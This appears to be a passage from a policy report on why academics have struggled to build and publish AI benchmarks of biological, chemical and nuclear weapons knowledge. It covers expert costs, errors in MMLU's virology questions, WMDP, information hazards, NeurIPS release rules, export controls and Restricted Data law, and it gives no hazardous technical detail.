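Neither a quiz nor a study on paper can test hands-on laboratory skill. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which 20 people wrote plans with the help of an AI model, and lists tacit knowledge, laboratory skill and troubleshooting among the things the trial did not capture. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* similarly argues that the field's existing tests do not answer sceptics who think physical obstacles matter most.

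Jia and colleagues reply that the manual skills are a weak obstacle. They estimate that a novice can learn basic techniques in days with supervision, or weeks without it, while learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. If they are right, a benchmark can leave out pipetting and focus on judgement. Few novices in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues finished the core tasks, which seems to count against this view. But finishing a sequence of tasks takes more than manual technique, and Jia and colleagues allow weeks to months for learning to do it. Both sides would agree that judgement is worth testing, and only an experienced scientist can write the questions that test it.

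### What went wrong in MMLU's virology questions

MMLU, the broad exam that most developers report, gives some idea of what happens when experts don't check a test closely. Graduate and undergraduate students collected its questions from free online sources. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 people recheck 100 questions in each of MMLU's 57 subjects. They estimate that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain an error. In virology, 57 of the 100 questions had errors, including 33 with a wrong answer key, 14 that were unclear, and 4 with more than one correct answer.

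Errors on this scale can reverse a comparison between models. The largest Llama 3.1 model scored 57% and ranked 16th on all 100 virology questions, but it scored 93% and tied for first on the sound questions alone. A wrong answer key marks correct answers as wrong, so the test underestimates a knowledgeable model. This is a minor problem in a test of general ability, but in a hazard test underestimating a model is more dangerous than overestimating it, because someone may release the model based on a low score.

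The faulty questions may also have affected WMDP's results. After unlearning, Zephyr-7B's score on MMLU virology fell from 52.4% to 22.9%, slightly below chance. The wrong answer keys had probably lowered the first score, so the real loss may have been larger.

Many of the wrong keys belong to simple questions, and Gema and colleagues suspect that these errors arose when the students' software extracted answers from a textbook. A careful reader with the book open could have caught them without training in virology. However, the people who rechecked the questions agreed less often about virology than about chemistry or logic. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.67 for virology, 0.95 for college chemistry and 1.0 for formal logic. The audit is good evidence that somebody has to check every answer, but weaker evidence that the checker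 needs a doctorate.

### A benchmark built from an attacker's tasks

The Biothreat Benchmark Generation project shows how much expert labour a more systematic design can require. Two consultancies, Nemesys Insights and Frontier Design Group, ran it as a trial limited to bacteria. They objected that existing benchmarks were large collections of unrelated questions. One model might answer four out of ten questions on each of ten tasks, while another answers all ten on five tasks and none on the rest. The second model scores 50 and the first scores 40, but these totals don't show that the second could help someone through five of the tasks from start to finish.

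Ackerman and colleagues arranged everything in a hierarchy to make such patterns visible. The top level has nine broad categories of activity, from deciding to seek a weapon to avoiding detection, which divide into 27 elements. Ten biosecurity experts reviewed a draft of the hierarchy and then listed the tasks each element would require, 117 in all. They marked each task as essential or merely helpful, and guessed how much an AI model could assist with it. The experts' past and present employers included the FBI, the White House science office and several medical and public health schools.

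Seven experts and eight non-experts then wrote questions that an attacker might ask. The non-experts, mostly graduate students, imitated attackers with little training, who may be more likely than states to attempt an attack and may gain more from using a chatbot. At least three people worked on each task, or five if the experts thought AI could help with it a lot. The team kept 1,361 of the 2,991 questions after removing those that were easy to answer without AI, incomprehensible, duplicated, or about terrorism in general.

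In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II*, Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues (2025) describe three sources for the prompts that a tester would type into a model: people who wrote them through a website, role-playing exercises in which participants acted as attackers, and existing benchmarks. These sources yielded over 7,000 candidates. The team removed duplicates, checked whether ordinary search tools could easily answer the remaining prompts, and reviewed the quality of the rest. This left 1,010 prompts, about one in seven.

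The finished benchmark has no answer key for experts to verify, but it needs them to grade the replies. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 15 specialists each graded between 200 and 400 of a model's replies. They rated every reply for accuracy, which is all a multiple-choice test would have measured, and also for completeness, novelty, hazard to the public, and how likely a user would be to accept it. The replies averaged 7.3 out of 10 for accuracy, 4.8 for completeness and 3.4 for hazard.

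At an assumed five minutes per reply, grading would take 250 to 500 hours and would have to be repeated for each new model. An answer key takes a lot of work to create but almost none to reuse. The team accepts that its method is slower than multiple choice but considers that it needs far fewer resources than red teaming, in which people simulate an attacker's decisions. *BioVeil MATRIX* (2026) credits the project with more realistic scenarios but notes that the project has no rubric for how a conversation escalates. The paper uses WMDP for its own comparison because WMDP is more standard.

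### What an expert question costs

The developers of two large benchmarks, WMDP and Humanity's Last Exam, have published sums of money that let readers calculate a price per question. Humanity's Last Exam (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), built at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests advanced academic knowledge in dozens of subjects but excludes questions on weapons of mass destruction.

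| | WMDP | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Published sum | Over $200,000 to develop | $500,000 in prizes |
| Public questions | 4,157 | 2,500 |
| Average per question | At least $48 | $200 |
| Writers | Academics and technical consultants | Nearly 1,000 contributors from over 500 institutions |
| Checking | At least two experts from different organisations | One to three reviews, then a second round for approval |

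The two averages measure different things, so WMDP's lower figure doesn't show that it was cheaper. Its $48 average covers three subjects, and more than half of the questions are about cybersecurity. If the cybersecurity questions had cost nothing, the biology and chemistry questions would have averaged about $104. The total budget also paid for at least 122 biology questions that the team wrote and then withheld. At an assumed $100 an hour, $48 pays for 29 minutes of work, which is very little for a writer, two checkers and two judges of sensitivity to share. The academics among them probably gave a good deal of unbudgeted time, or their universities paid for it.

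The $200 figure for Humanity's Last Exam is only an average of prizes. The 50 best questions won $5,000 each and the next 500 won $500 each, so at least 78% of the published questions earned their writers no cash. Those writers were listed as contributors to the paper, as anyone with an accepted question could be. The prize money also excludes the reviewers' time, the organisers' salaries and the computing. Contributors made over 70,000 attempts to stump the leading models, and about 13,000 of the questions did so and went to human reviewers. The prizes come to $38 for each of those 13,000 questions, which is less than WMDP's average.

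Both sets of figures suggest that cash paid for only part of the work. A researcher who budgets $48 or $200 per question for a benchmark would run out of money unless she can offer experts something they want besides money.

### Why chemistry gets fewer questions

WMDP has 1,520 biology questions and 412 on chemistry. Some chemistry topics have very few questions. Purification, for instance, has only 20, so a blind guesser's score on it has a standard deviation of nearly 10 percentage points. The Biothreat Benchmark Generation project started with bacteria and listed viruses and protozoa as its next subjects. Developers that do test chemistry may still turn to biologists for help. One safety policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* describes a set of restricted biology and chemistry queries that the developer built with SecureBio.

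People whose main fear is a global catastrophe put biology first because a pathogen can multiply and spread after its release, whereas the harm from a chemical is limited by the amount released. The COVID-19 pandemic and advances in synthetic biology also drew attention to biology. Chemical weapons have a much longer record of use in war, though, so ranking the risks by likelihood instead of worst case might give a different order.

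Chemists reasonably object to tests that treat "chem-bio" as one subject. A biologist can organise a test around a list of named organisms, but in chemistry the danger depends as much on the starting materials, conditions, quantity and route of exposure as on the substance itself. A quiz about 500 dangerous compounds would show whether a model recognises them, but not whether it could plan a synthesis or work out why one had failed. Question writers who have never scaled up a reaction are also unlikely to ask about the problems that come with larger quantities. For example, a cook who can make a spoonful of caramel may ruin a vat of it, because the middle stays hot and keeps darkening after the burner is off. Much of a chemist's evidence also comes as spectra and other instrument readings, which a text-only test leaves out.

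It is unclear how much this affects scores. Ren and colleagues found a strong correlation between WMDP's chemistry scores and general ability, so a better chemistry test might rank models in much the same order. It could still change the conclusion about whether a given model knows enough to be dangerous.

### Money, contact or reluctance

Universities employ virologists, chemists and historians of terrorism, often on the same campus as computer scientists. The need for experts therefore can't by itself explain why academics would not have built these benchmarks.

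Money is part of the explanation, but probably not the largest part. An ordinary research grant could cover $200,000, though that is far more than a typical language benchmark needs. Researchers can also recruit experts without spending much. Most of the people who wrote Humanity's Last Exam were professors, researchers and holders of graduate degrees, and Gema and colleagues, nearly all of them at universities, organised the rechecking of 5,700 questions. Some of the support for WMDP did come from programmes devoted to AI safety. One of its two lead authors held a doctoral fellowship in "AI existential safety", and two other contributors had support from a training programme for alignment researchers. That does not show whether an ordinary funder would have refused.

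The evidence is better for a shortage of contact between experts in different fields. Cai describes SecureBio as one of the few organisations that work on both AI and biology. The staffing of the benchmarks supports him, although SecureBio benefits from being thought rare. Two of the people who worked on WMDP belonged to both SecureBio and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and so connected university biology with a machine learning project. For the bacterial benchmark, two consultancies brought together a pathogen researcher linked to Cambridge, a professor of terrorism studies and a doctoral student in criminology. All three were already at universities, but no university had put them on the same project.

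An open call for questions, which worked for Humanity's Last Exam, would work poorly for a hazard benchmark. Humanity's Last Exam could accept questions from strangers because a bad question on a subject such as hummingbird anatomy does no harm. The organisers of a hazard benchmark would have to vet contributors before receiving any questions, and a machine learning group is unlikely to have the contacts to do this.

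Academic researchers had some contact with biosecurity experts, but not much. The forum post *A call for a quantitative report card for AI bioterrorism* lists MIT among the organizations that ran red-teaming exercises on biological misuse, along with the RAND Corporation, OpenAI, and Anthropic with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. So at least one university had people interested in the problem and able to work on it. The post also describes such exercises as expensive, and they don't produce a set of questions that other researchers can reuse.

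Reluctance is the hardest of the three to assess, because experts who declined to take part don't appear in any paper. A fair number did agree, including the ten who reviewed the bacterial scheme, the 15 who graded replies, and the dozens who supplied virology problems. Some others may be willing but unable. Ackerman and colleagues mention earlier experiments they can't describe because of non-disclosure agreements and security concerns, and people who have worked on threats for governments often face similar limits. A microbiologist may also see little benefit in a machine learning paper if her own department will give her little credit for it. These are plausible reasons for a slow start, but nobody seems to have measured them.

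The need for experts is also changing as models improve. Two computational biologists, assisted by language models, led the design of the scenarios for *DRYLAB-Bench* (2026), which tests how well AI agents can carry out risky biological design tasks. A small university group could do the same. But Cai reports that leading models score close to the maximum on many existing biology tests, and most specialists would have to get a question wrong for it to still separate those models. A group writing such questions may need fewer experts than Li and colleagues did in 2024, but those experts will need to be more skilled.

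## Information hazards and the norm of open release

Suppose a university group has found and paid its experts and now has several hundred verified answers about dangerous science. Its field expects it to post them on a public website. The group then has to consider how much harm that would do and whether the field would accept a more limited release.

### How true information can cause harm

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. He sorted these hazards by the form the information takes.

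The magicians' guild can illustrate three of Bostrom's categories. Full instructions for the vanishing teapot are a data hazard, because a thief could follow them. A remark that the secret lies in the table is an idea hazard, because a skilled rival could work out the rest without instructions. An emergency guild meeting about the teapot creates an attention hazard, because a thief who faced 500 tricks now knows which one to study. This can happen even when the information is already public, since someone who wants to do harm has a huge number of methods to search through and benefits from learning which ones worry the experts. Bostrom warns that secrecy can have the same effect, because a clumsy attempt to hide something suggests that it is valuable.

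Another of Bostrom's categories concerns reputation. Serious academics may avoid a subject that attracts cranks, for fear of looking like cranks themselves. Machine learning researchers who thought that talk of AI and bioweapons sounded like science fiction would have had this reason to stay away, though it is unrelated to what an attacker might learn. Bostrom did not estimate how common or serious any of these hazards are.

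*Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (Esvelt, 2018) applied the idea to biology after a team built the horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA and published its method. Specialists already knew this was possible, but most other people didn't until news reports spelled out what the work implied. Esvelt blamed the scientific credit system, which leads researchers to hide their plans so that rivals can't publish first. As a result, they hear no warnings until the results exist.

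*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) proposes ways to judge how hazardous a finding is, mainly by asking how much it adds to a person's ability to cause harm beyond what is already widely available. If a weapon requires several pieces of knowledge, the hardest piece to discover is the most hazardous, and any one piece matters less while many others remain unknown. The hazard also depends on who the likely attackers are. A few sophisticated attackers could probably rediscover an easy finding themselves, so publishing it adds little risk, but a large number of unskilled attackers might be unable to cause harm without it.

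Lewis and colleagues also describe a case in which caution backfired. In 2013 a team reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise, but withheld the genetic sequence, which limited how many groups could work on a treatment. When other laboratories obtained samples of the bacterium, their results contradicted the original findings about both the sequence and the antitoxins.

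### What an answer key adds to the facts in it

Every fact in an answer key may already be in a library, but only the key collects those facts in one place, confirms that they are correct, and shows which ones experts thought worth asking about.

Confirmation matters because it reduces trial and error. Suppose the vanishing teapot trick has ten steps, and the internet offers three versions of each step, one of them right. There are then $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ possible routines. An apprentice who learns only at the end whether the teapot has vanished would need about 29,525 attempts on average. If she can tell at once whether each step has worked, she needs an average of two tries per step, or 20 in all. With an answer key she needs no trials, even though every version of every step was already public.

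The key therefore saves her a great deal of work in one case and very little in the other, depending on how easily she can find a mistake. Jia, Bostock and Mak estimate that this kind of judgement takes years to acquire in a laboratory. A key that covers troubleshooting would be more hazardous than one that covers the names and properties of organisms.

Readers can also guess from the choice of questions where experts think the difficulty of an attack lies, for example if the experts start from a threat model and write 50 questions about one stage and two about another. The wrong options may help readers too, since many of them are common mistakes to avoid.

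Esvelt's proposal for screening DNA orders shows that he considered a list of hazardous sequences more dangerous than the individual sequences on it. Companies would check each order against a database of these sequences. Many are publicly available online, but he wanted to keep the database private, and ideally no contributing expert would see what the others had added.

Still, the answer key to a multiple-choice benchmark makes a poor manual, because the questions are fragments in no useful order and the key leaves out whatever the writers assumed everyone knew. Better-designed benchmarks are more hazardous. *ABC-Bench* favours tasks that follow the successive steps of an attack, and the solutions to those tasks would come closer to a set of instructions. Its design principles also include minimising information hazards.

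### Why machine learning expects public data

Machine learning researchers have practical reasons to want a benchmark's questions and answers to be public. A second group can then rerun a test and see whether it gets the same score. Other researchers can reuse the questions for purposes the makers never thought of, and reviewers can read them before recommending a paper. Public data also let people find mistakes years later. Gema and colleagues could find the errors in MMLU's virology questions only because anyone can download MMLU.

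Conferences turned these habits into rules. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) write in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* that NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019 and a track for datasets and benchmarks in 2021, and that other leading conferences followed. They complain that the field applies the standard least to safety claims, where it matters most. A group that reports a score on an image benchmark normally releases its code and data, while a company that reports no dangerous uplift from its model may publish only a few paragraphs of prose.

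NeurIPS renamed the track "Evaluations & Datasets" for 2026. Its call for papers requires authors to give every reviewer access to their data and code at submission, without the need for a personal request to the lead researcher (NeurIPS, 2026). Organisers can reject a paper without review if its authors don't comply. Under the hosting guidelines, authors whose paper is accepted must also make their dataset public by the deadline for the final version, or the conference may remove the paper from its proceedings (NeurIPS, 2026).

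NeurIPS (2026) explains two exceptions in its answers to common questions. One is that authors may keep a private hold-out set of questions that they never release, but the public part should be the paper's main contribution. NeurIPS's *DatasetsBenchmarks FAQ*, which predates the name change, contains the same rule.

Authors may also limit access to people with credentials if the public good requires it. The procedure must be open to a large section of the public, give access quickly, and be guaranteed to last for many years. NeurIPS gives ethically sensitive medical data as an example and recommends the system used by PhysioNet, which admits anyone who has learned and accepted the rules for handling data about human subjects. NeurIPS describes such limits as exceptional, and authors who misuse them risk rejection without review.

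This second exception is poorly suited to benchmarks about weapons. A hospital that shares patient records mainly worries about careless researchers, and a short course in handling data reduces that risk. The makers of a hazard benchmark worry about someone who would take the course and falsely agree to every rule. They would want slow checks and a short list of users, but the exception's conditions allow neither.

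A team whose benchmark has a dangerous answer key could cite the NeurIPS Code of Ethics both for withholding the key and for releasing it. NeurIPS adopted the code in April 2023 (Bengio, Luccioni and Raji, 2023, *Announcing the NeurIPS Code of Ethics*). NeurIPS asks researchers to consider whether people could misuse their technology to injure or kill. It also refuses research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal, which would not exclude a benchmark meant to prevent misuse. In the clause on responsible release, NeurIPS asks for safeguards on models with a high risk of misuse but does not mention datasets. In another clause, it asks researchers to provide enough information to reproduce their results.

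The main conference track gives authors more freedom. NeurIPS (2026) encourages them to link to their data and describe any restrictions on access, but lets them justify doing otherwise. A team whose paper mainly presents a new unlearning method, with a benchmark attached, might therefore submit to the main track and withhold some of the questions. A paper whose main contribution is the benchmark belongs in the stricter track. These rules are from 2026, two years after WMDP appeared, so they are better evidence of what a team would face now than of what would have deterred one in 2022.

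### The conflict, premise by premise

The case against publishing can be set out as follows.

1. A credible benchmark must be public, including its answer key.
2. A public answer key on weapons would spread hazardous knowledge.
3. Therefore nobody can responsibly publish a credible benchmark on weapons.

People often share somewhat hazardous knowledge responsibly. Medical schools, for example, teach future doctors which doses kill. So the argument that a benchmark's answer key shouldn't be published because it is hazardous needs a further premise, that the harm from publishing it would exceed the benefit.

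Lewis and colleagues recommend comparing how much a disclosure would help people with good intentions and how much it would help people with bad ones. Most people with good intentions need only the scores. A government office that wants to know whether a new model is dangerous can act on a score of 70% without reading the questions. The answer key mainly helps researchers who want to check it or test unlearning methods on their own computers. So the extra premise is plausible for the answer key, but not for the scores.

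### Hidden test sets and what they protect

The first premise looks too strong, because machine learning researchers already trust some tests that outsiders cannot read. These tests are usually kept private to prevent contamination, which happens when a model's training data include the test. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that contamination can inflate a model's apparent ability even when the questions only resemble the training data.

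A hidden set helps to detect this. Suppose the doctoral student with the railway timetables publishes 2,000 questions and keeps 500 similar ones to herself. A new model scores 40% on the public questions and 32% on the hidden ones. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two scores and $n_1$ and $n_2$ the numbers of questions, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

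which comes to 2.4 percentage points. The gap of 8 points is more than three times as large, so chance is an unlikely explanation, and the model has probably seen the public questions. With only 50 hidden questions, the standard error would be 6.7 points and the same gap would prove little.

Contamination, in which a model memorises a test's answers from its training data, has different consequences when the test covers hazardous knowledge. A contaminated score on a reasoning test is misleading because the model may be unable to reason. A contaminated score on a hazard test also exaggerates what the model knows about the rest of the subject, but the model does know the memorised facts and could repeat them to a user. Putting the answer key online therefore helps to create the danger that the test was supposed to measure.

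Researchers' acceptance of hidden sets therefore weakens the first premise without refuting it. NeurIPS allows a hidden part only if the public part is enough to support the paper, and a benchmark made up entirely of dangerous questions has no such part. The timetable student can also publish her hidden questions once models have saturated the benchmark, so that other people can look for errors, whereas the questions in a weapons test might never be publishable.

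Some benchmark makers publish their method but withhold the sensitive content. The release policy of *BioDisclose* (2026), a test of what models disclose about biomedical hazards, gives anyone access to the scoring rubric, the code, the overall results and cleaned-up descriptions of the 24 scenarios, with placeholders for restricted names and procedural details. Readers can judge whether the scoring makes sense, but they can't check whether the original prompts were realistic. They also couldn't check an answer key, if there were one.

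Vishwarupe and colleagues want NeurIPS to recognise degrees of credibility. Authors making safety claims about a leading model would normally have to release everything needed to rerun the test. If that were too dangerous, a confidential panel of five to seven university researchers and staff of government AI institutes would examine the material and publish a statement on whether it was adequate. If the panel couldn't see the material either, the authors could mention the result as background but not use it to argue that a model was safe. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that the panel might leak the material or become too friendly with the companies, so they propose fixed terms, access logs and a ban on judging recent collaborators.

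They suggest starting with at most five papers a year, and concede that NeurIPS lacks the secure infrastructure and legal agreements even for that many. A university group that wanted recognition for a secret benchmark in 2026 would therefore have had to persuade NeurIPS to create a procedure. Companies don't need one, because they can decide whether to release a model by using a private test, without publishing anything about it. Lewis and colleagues observe that universities seldom grant tenure for papers that researchers chose not to publish. The norm of openness doesn't stop anyone from building a secret benchmark, but it puts most of the burden of secrecy on academics.

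### The reply that the material is already in print

The second premise is open to challenge because much of the material is already public. The WMDP team drew many of its biology questions from open-access papers. By the main test Lewis and colleagues propose, a fact anyone can find adds almost nothing to an attacker's abilities.

One argument is that curating hazardous information adds a hazard of its own. Another is that publication draws attention to the information. Because of this second concern, Esvelt left citations out of a passage about dangerous information that was already online, and he told readers he had done so deliberately. He compared adding links to such material to overusing common land, where each person does little damage but together they ruin it.

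Lewis and colleagues give two historical examples of harm caused by drawing attention to biological weapons. The ban on these weapons in the Geneva protocols led Japan to believe that Western powers thought them useful, and Japan went on to develop and use them. Decades later, American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to begin a biological weapons programme. Both warnings concerned a whole class of weapon and involved no technical details. These examples suggest that announcing a hazard benchmark carries some risk even if its makers withhold the questions. That risk was probably small by 2024, when companies and governments were already discussing AI and biological weapons in public.

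The argument from curation seems stronger than the one from attention because it applies to answer keys in particular, but AI is weakening it. A capable chatbot can collect scattered facts and rank them by importance in a minute. If a model without safeguards can already answer every question on a test, the key gives little help to anyone who has that model, beyond confirming which answers are right. But by then the benchmark is saturated and no longer very informative. It is most useful while models still get many questions wrong, which is also when people could learn the most from its key.

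Nobody has measured how much a published answer key would help an attacker. Lewis and colleagues argue that such uncertainty usually calls for caution, since underestimating a hazard does more harm than overestimating it. Hazards can also grow after publication, for example when a necessary technique becomes cheap. The botulinum case is a warning against excessive caution, because withholding that sequence obstructed work on a treatment. Withholding an answer key does less harm, mainly by making errors in the key harder to find. The second premise therefore holds up fairly well for keys that cover troubleshooting or follow the steps of an attack, and poorly for keys made of textbook facts.

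### The topics that Humanity's Last Exam left out

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) and Scale AI, which had both contributed to WMDP earlier in 2024, intended to publish their new test, Humanity's Last Exam. They told the experts they invited to write questions not to submit any related to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons, or to virology. The rule appears under the heading "Weaponization Restrictions" in CAIS's *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam* and in Scale AI's page of the same title (2024), which came out on 16 September.

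The ban on virology stands out because virology is an academic discipline, and much of it has nothing to do with weapons. The organisers did not ban biology or chemistry as a whole. In the published exam, 11% of the questions are on biology or medicine and 7% are on chemistry. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the journal article by the exam's organisers and contributors, mentions a ban on content related to weapons of mass destruction but gives no reason for it in the main text.

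Differences between the two projects can explain why one published thousands of questions related to weapons while the exam refused to accept any. Contributors to the exam had to write questions that a quick online search could not answer, and they could draw on unpublished research. A dangerous question that met this standard would contain the sort of information that Lewis and colleagues consider most hazardous, and nobody could defend it by saying that the answer was already in print. Each question also needed a detailed solution, which would reveal more than an answer key does.

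The order of the checks made things worse, because human reviewers saw only questions that several leading AI models had already failed to answer correctly. A dangerous question could therefore have passed through several computer systems before any specialist noticed it. A ban on whole topics is crude, but contributors can follow it without judging what is dangerous. A team of specialists can make finer distinctions. The Virology Capabilities Test, for instance, covers laboratory troubleshooting with possible dual uses but leaves out explicitly hazardous material, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*.

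The exam's organisers banned certain topics to deal with dangerous material, and used secrecy to guard against contamination. CAIS promised to keep a small set of questions private to catch models that had memorised the public ones. The journal article lists models released after the exam in a separate group, because their makers had access to the questions. The best model in the original group scored 8.5%, and GPT-5, a later one, scored 25.3%. Some or all of that increase may be real progress, but readers can't tell from the public questions alone.

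The ban shows that people who were willing to publish WMDP still thought these subjects unsuitable for a public exam with open submissions. For WMDP, they had withheld the most sensitive questions and used less dangerous proxy questions in place of the dangerous ones. When public release was a fixed requirement, they dropped the subjects. This supports part of the argument about academia, because a university group that followed the field's normal practice and took the danger seriously would also have had to choose between releasing everything and covering these subjects.

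But a nonprofit and a company made the rule, so the ban does not show what university researchers would have chosen. The organisers may also have had reasons other than information hazards, such as concern about export controls or bad publicity, or a belief that WMDP already covered the subject. Nor does the ban show that a benchmark of hazardous knowledge is impossible to publish, because the same two organisations had just helped to publish one.

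Humanity's Last Exam remained relevant to dangerous biology despite the ban. Zhang and colleagues included 18 of its questions in their study of how much AI models help novices with dual-use biology, and asked participants to keep all the study's questions confidential.

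## Export controls, nuclear secrecy and university rules

A research group has to consider the legal status of its questions separately from the information hazard, because export law controls information based on its connection to certain goods. The group can break the law by sending questions abroad even if it judges them harmless. Export law can cover a fighter jet's maintenance manual, for example, although nobody could cause mass harm with the manual alone. A group can also be legally free to post questions online that it judges dangerous. The team that built horsepox virus from synthetic DNA published its method in an ordinary scientific journal.

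### Two sets of export rules

The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover the weapons and military equipment on the US Munitions List, including some chemical and biological agents. The regulations also cover technical data about those items. The Code of Federal Regulations (2004) defines technical data as the information needed to design, make, operate, test, repair or modify such an item. This includes blueprints, photographs and written instructions.

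The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover a wide range of goods, software and technology, much of it dual use. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, whether an item subject to the EAR needs a licence depends on what it is, where it is going and who will use it.

Under both sets of rules, giving controlled information to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export, so a machine learning group could make one by discussing such information at a meeting with foreign doctoral students. Most benchmark questions are unlikely to raise this problem. A question about how to produce a listed agent might count as technical data, even in multiple-choice form, though one about the history of a weapons programme would not.

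### How publication protects university work

Published information is largely exempt from both regimes. Under the EAR, unclassified technology counts as published once the public can get it, for example from a library or an open website, and pass it on without restriction. The exemption also lets researchers send an unpublished "computer-readable dataset" to co-authors, reviewers or the organisers of an open conference, provided they intend to make it public if it is accepted. The exceptions concern some encryption software and files for making guns, not biology or chemistry.

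Fundamental research has its own exemption, which covers results that scientists ordinarily publish and share, if the researchers have accepted no restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* states that "a large segment of academic research" qualifies.

The ITAR reach a similar result through their definition of technical data, which excludes scientific principles commonly taught in universities and information in the public domain (Code of Federal Regulations, 2022). The clause that puts fundamental research in the public domain, quoted in guidance from Stony Brook University, applies to accredited institutions of higher learning in the United States. An American university department fits that description better than the team that built WMDP, the best-known benchmark, because that team included companies, nonprofits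 and universities in India, Japan and Australia.

The University of Mississippi warns its researchers that the exemptions cover only research results, so training a foreign national to use military equipment may still require a licence. Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview* says that sending even public information to an embargoed country may require a licence. These limits matter more to a group that works closely with foreign partners than to one that publishes a benchmark online.

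### When caution costs a group its exemption

Suppose a university group writes 1,000 questions, publishes 900 and keeps the 100 most dangerous for private testing. The 900 are outside the EAR once they are public. But when researchers decide to restrict results, any technology in those results becomes subject to the EAR. Keeping the 100 questions is legal, and sharing many of them probably requires no licence, but the group must check whether one is needed before showing them to a colleague abroad or a foreign student at the same university.

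Under the ITAR, university research stops counting as fundamental if the university or its researchers accept restrictions on publishing the results, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2022). A foundation that reserved the right to veto dangerous questions could therefore remove the exemption for fundamental research, even though its request would be sensible. The EAR are more accommodating when a group volunteers for review by the US government. Its work still counts as intended for publication if it follows the outcome of the review when it releases the results.

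Export law is easiest to comply with for groups that publish everything, but those are the groups that people worried about information hazards would most like to stop. WMDP withheld some sensitive biology questions, which made compliance harder.

### What the WMDP review suggests for a small group

After experts had filtered the questions, Li and colleagues had outside counsel help assess whether publishing WMDP would comply with US export controls, including the ITAR and the EAR. They then released the benchmark, so both sets of rules evidently permit a large public test of this kind. The paper describes the finished set as free of export-controlled information but doesn't set out the legal reasoning, so other groups can't reuse that reasoning.

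A professor with a small grant probably can't afford outside counsel, but she may not need it. Many American universities employ export-control staff, who advise researchers for free and write guidance like that from Stony Brook and Mississippi. These staff may not be able to give a confident answer, because they usually deal with equipment, travel and foreign visitors, and a list of questions for a chatbot would be new to most of them.

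Asking the government may not settle whether a benchmark is subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Bureau of Industry and Security issues advisory opinions, but under its own rules nobody may rely on one as a ruling that an item is subject to the EAR. A research group also has to do the analysis twice, once under the EAR and once under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations. In 2016, officials aligned only some of the two regimes' definitions, as the Bureau acknowledged in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations*.

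### Nuclear weapons and Restricted Data

The law is much stricter for nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, "Restricted Data" covers all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (such as plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy, except what the government has declassified. Ordinary government information becomes secret when an official classifies it. According to the National Academies' *A Review of the Department of Energy Classification* (1995), the Energy Department regards Restricted Data as "born classified", meaning that it is secret from the moment it exists, even if the government had no part in creating it.

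The US government has classified private companies' research. An Australian firm, Silex Systems, began developing a laser process for enriching uranium in 1992. In June 2001, a notice in the Federal Register (2001) announced that the US Secretary of Energy had classified parts of the process. Secrecy News (2001) reported that the owners did not contest the decision. Energy Department officials later told Secrecy News they recalled at least two other cases, including one involving a company's work on laser fusion in the early 1970s.

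The rules are less clear about when private information becomes secret. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify privately generated information, and they must do so in writing and notify the public. But the same rules presume that new information within the definition is classified until an official decides otherwise. Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, read the Act as covering even a Princeton undergraduate who worked something out alone. A university group would therefore be unwise to assume it can publish because it has received no written notice.

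The best-known court case suggests that using public sources is no defence. In 1979 the US government sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which drew on interviews and public material. The government argued that the danger lay in putting the concepts together, and a judge granted a preliminary injunction. The government dropped the case later that year, after a newspaper had printed similar information, so no higher court ruled on the argument.

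Criminal penalties under the Act require intent to injure the United States or reason to believe that someone will use the data to do so. The makers of a safety benchmark have no such intent. But Zhang and Henderson warn that the judge in the *Progressive* case seemed to assume "reason to believe" once the information looked harmful.

Three of the rules are especially awkward for a benchmark:

- Officials may classify a large collection of unclassified facts if their selection, arrangement or completeness makes the whole sensitive. An answer key is a selection of facts.
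- Anyone who plans to publish material that might contain Restricted Data must first have the Energy Department review it.
- People with access to Restricted Data may not confirm the accuracy of suspected secrets in the open literature.

The ban on confirming answers may be the most serious barrier, because it bars the people best able to check a nuclear answer key from doing so. A weapons designer who told a benchmark team that answer C is right could be committing an offence, while a virologist can confirm an answer about viruses. Without weapons designers, a team would have to publish answers it couldn't verify, and an uncleared physicist who wrote correct answers might have produced Restricted Data.

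The classification rules presume that information about basic physics, civilian power reactors (apart from enrichment technology) and the general effects of nuclear weapons is unclassified. Officials may not classify new information if they significantly doubt that it needs to be secret. A university could therefore write hundreds of lawful questions on these subjects. The questions would test knowledge closer to a nuclear engineering course than to weapons design, and nobody outside government could easily check whether scores correlated with knowledge of the secret material.

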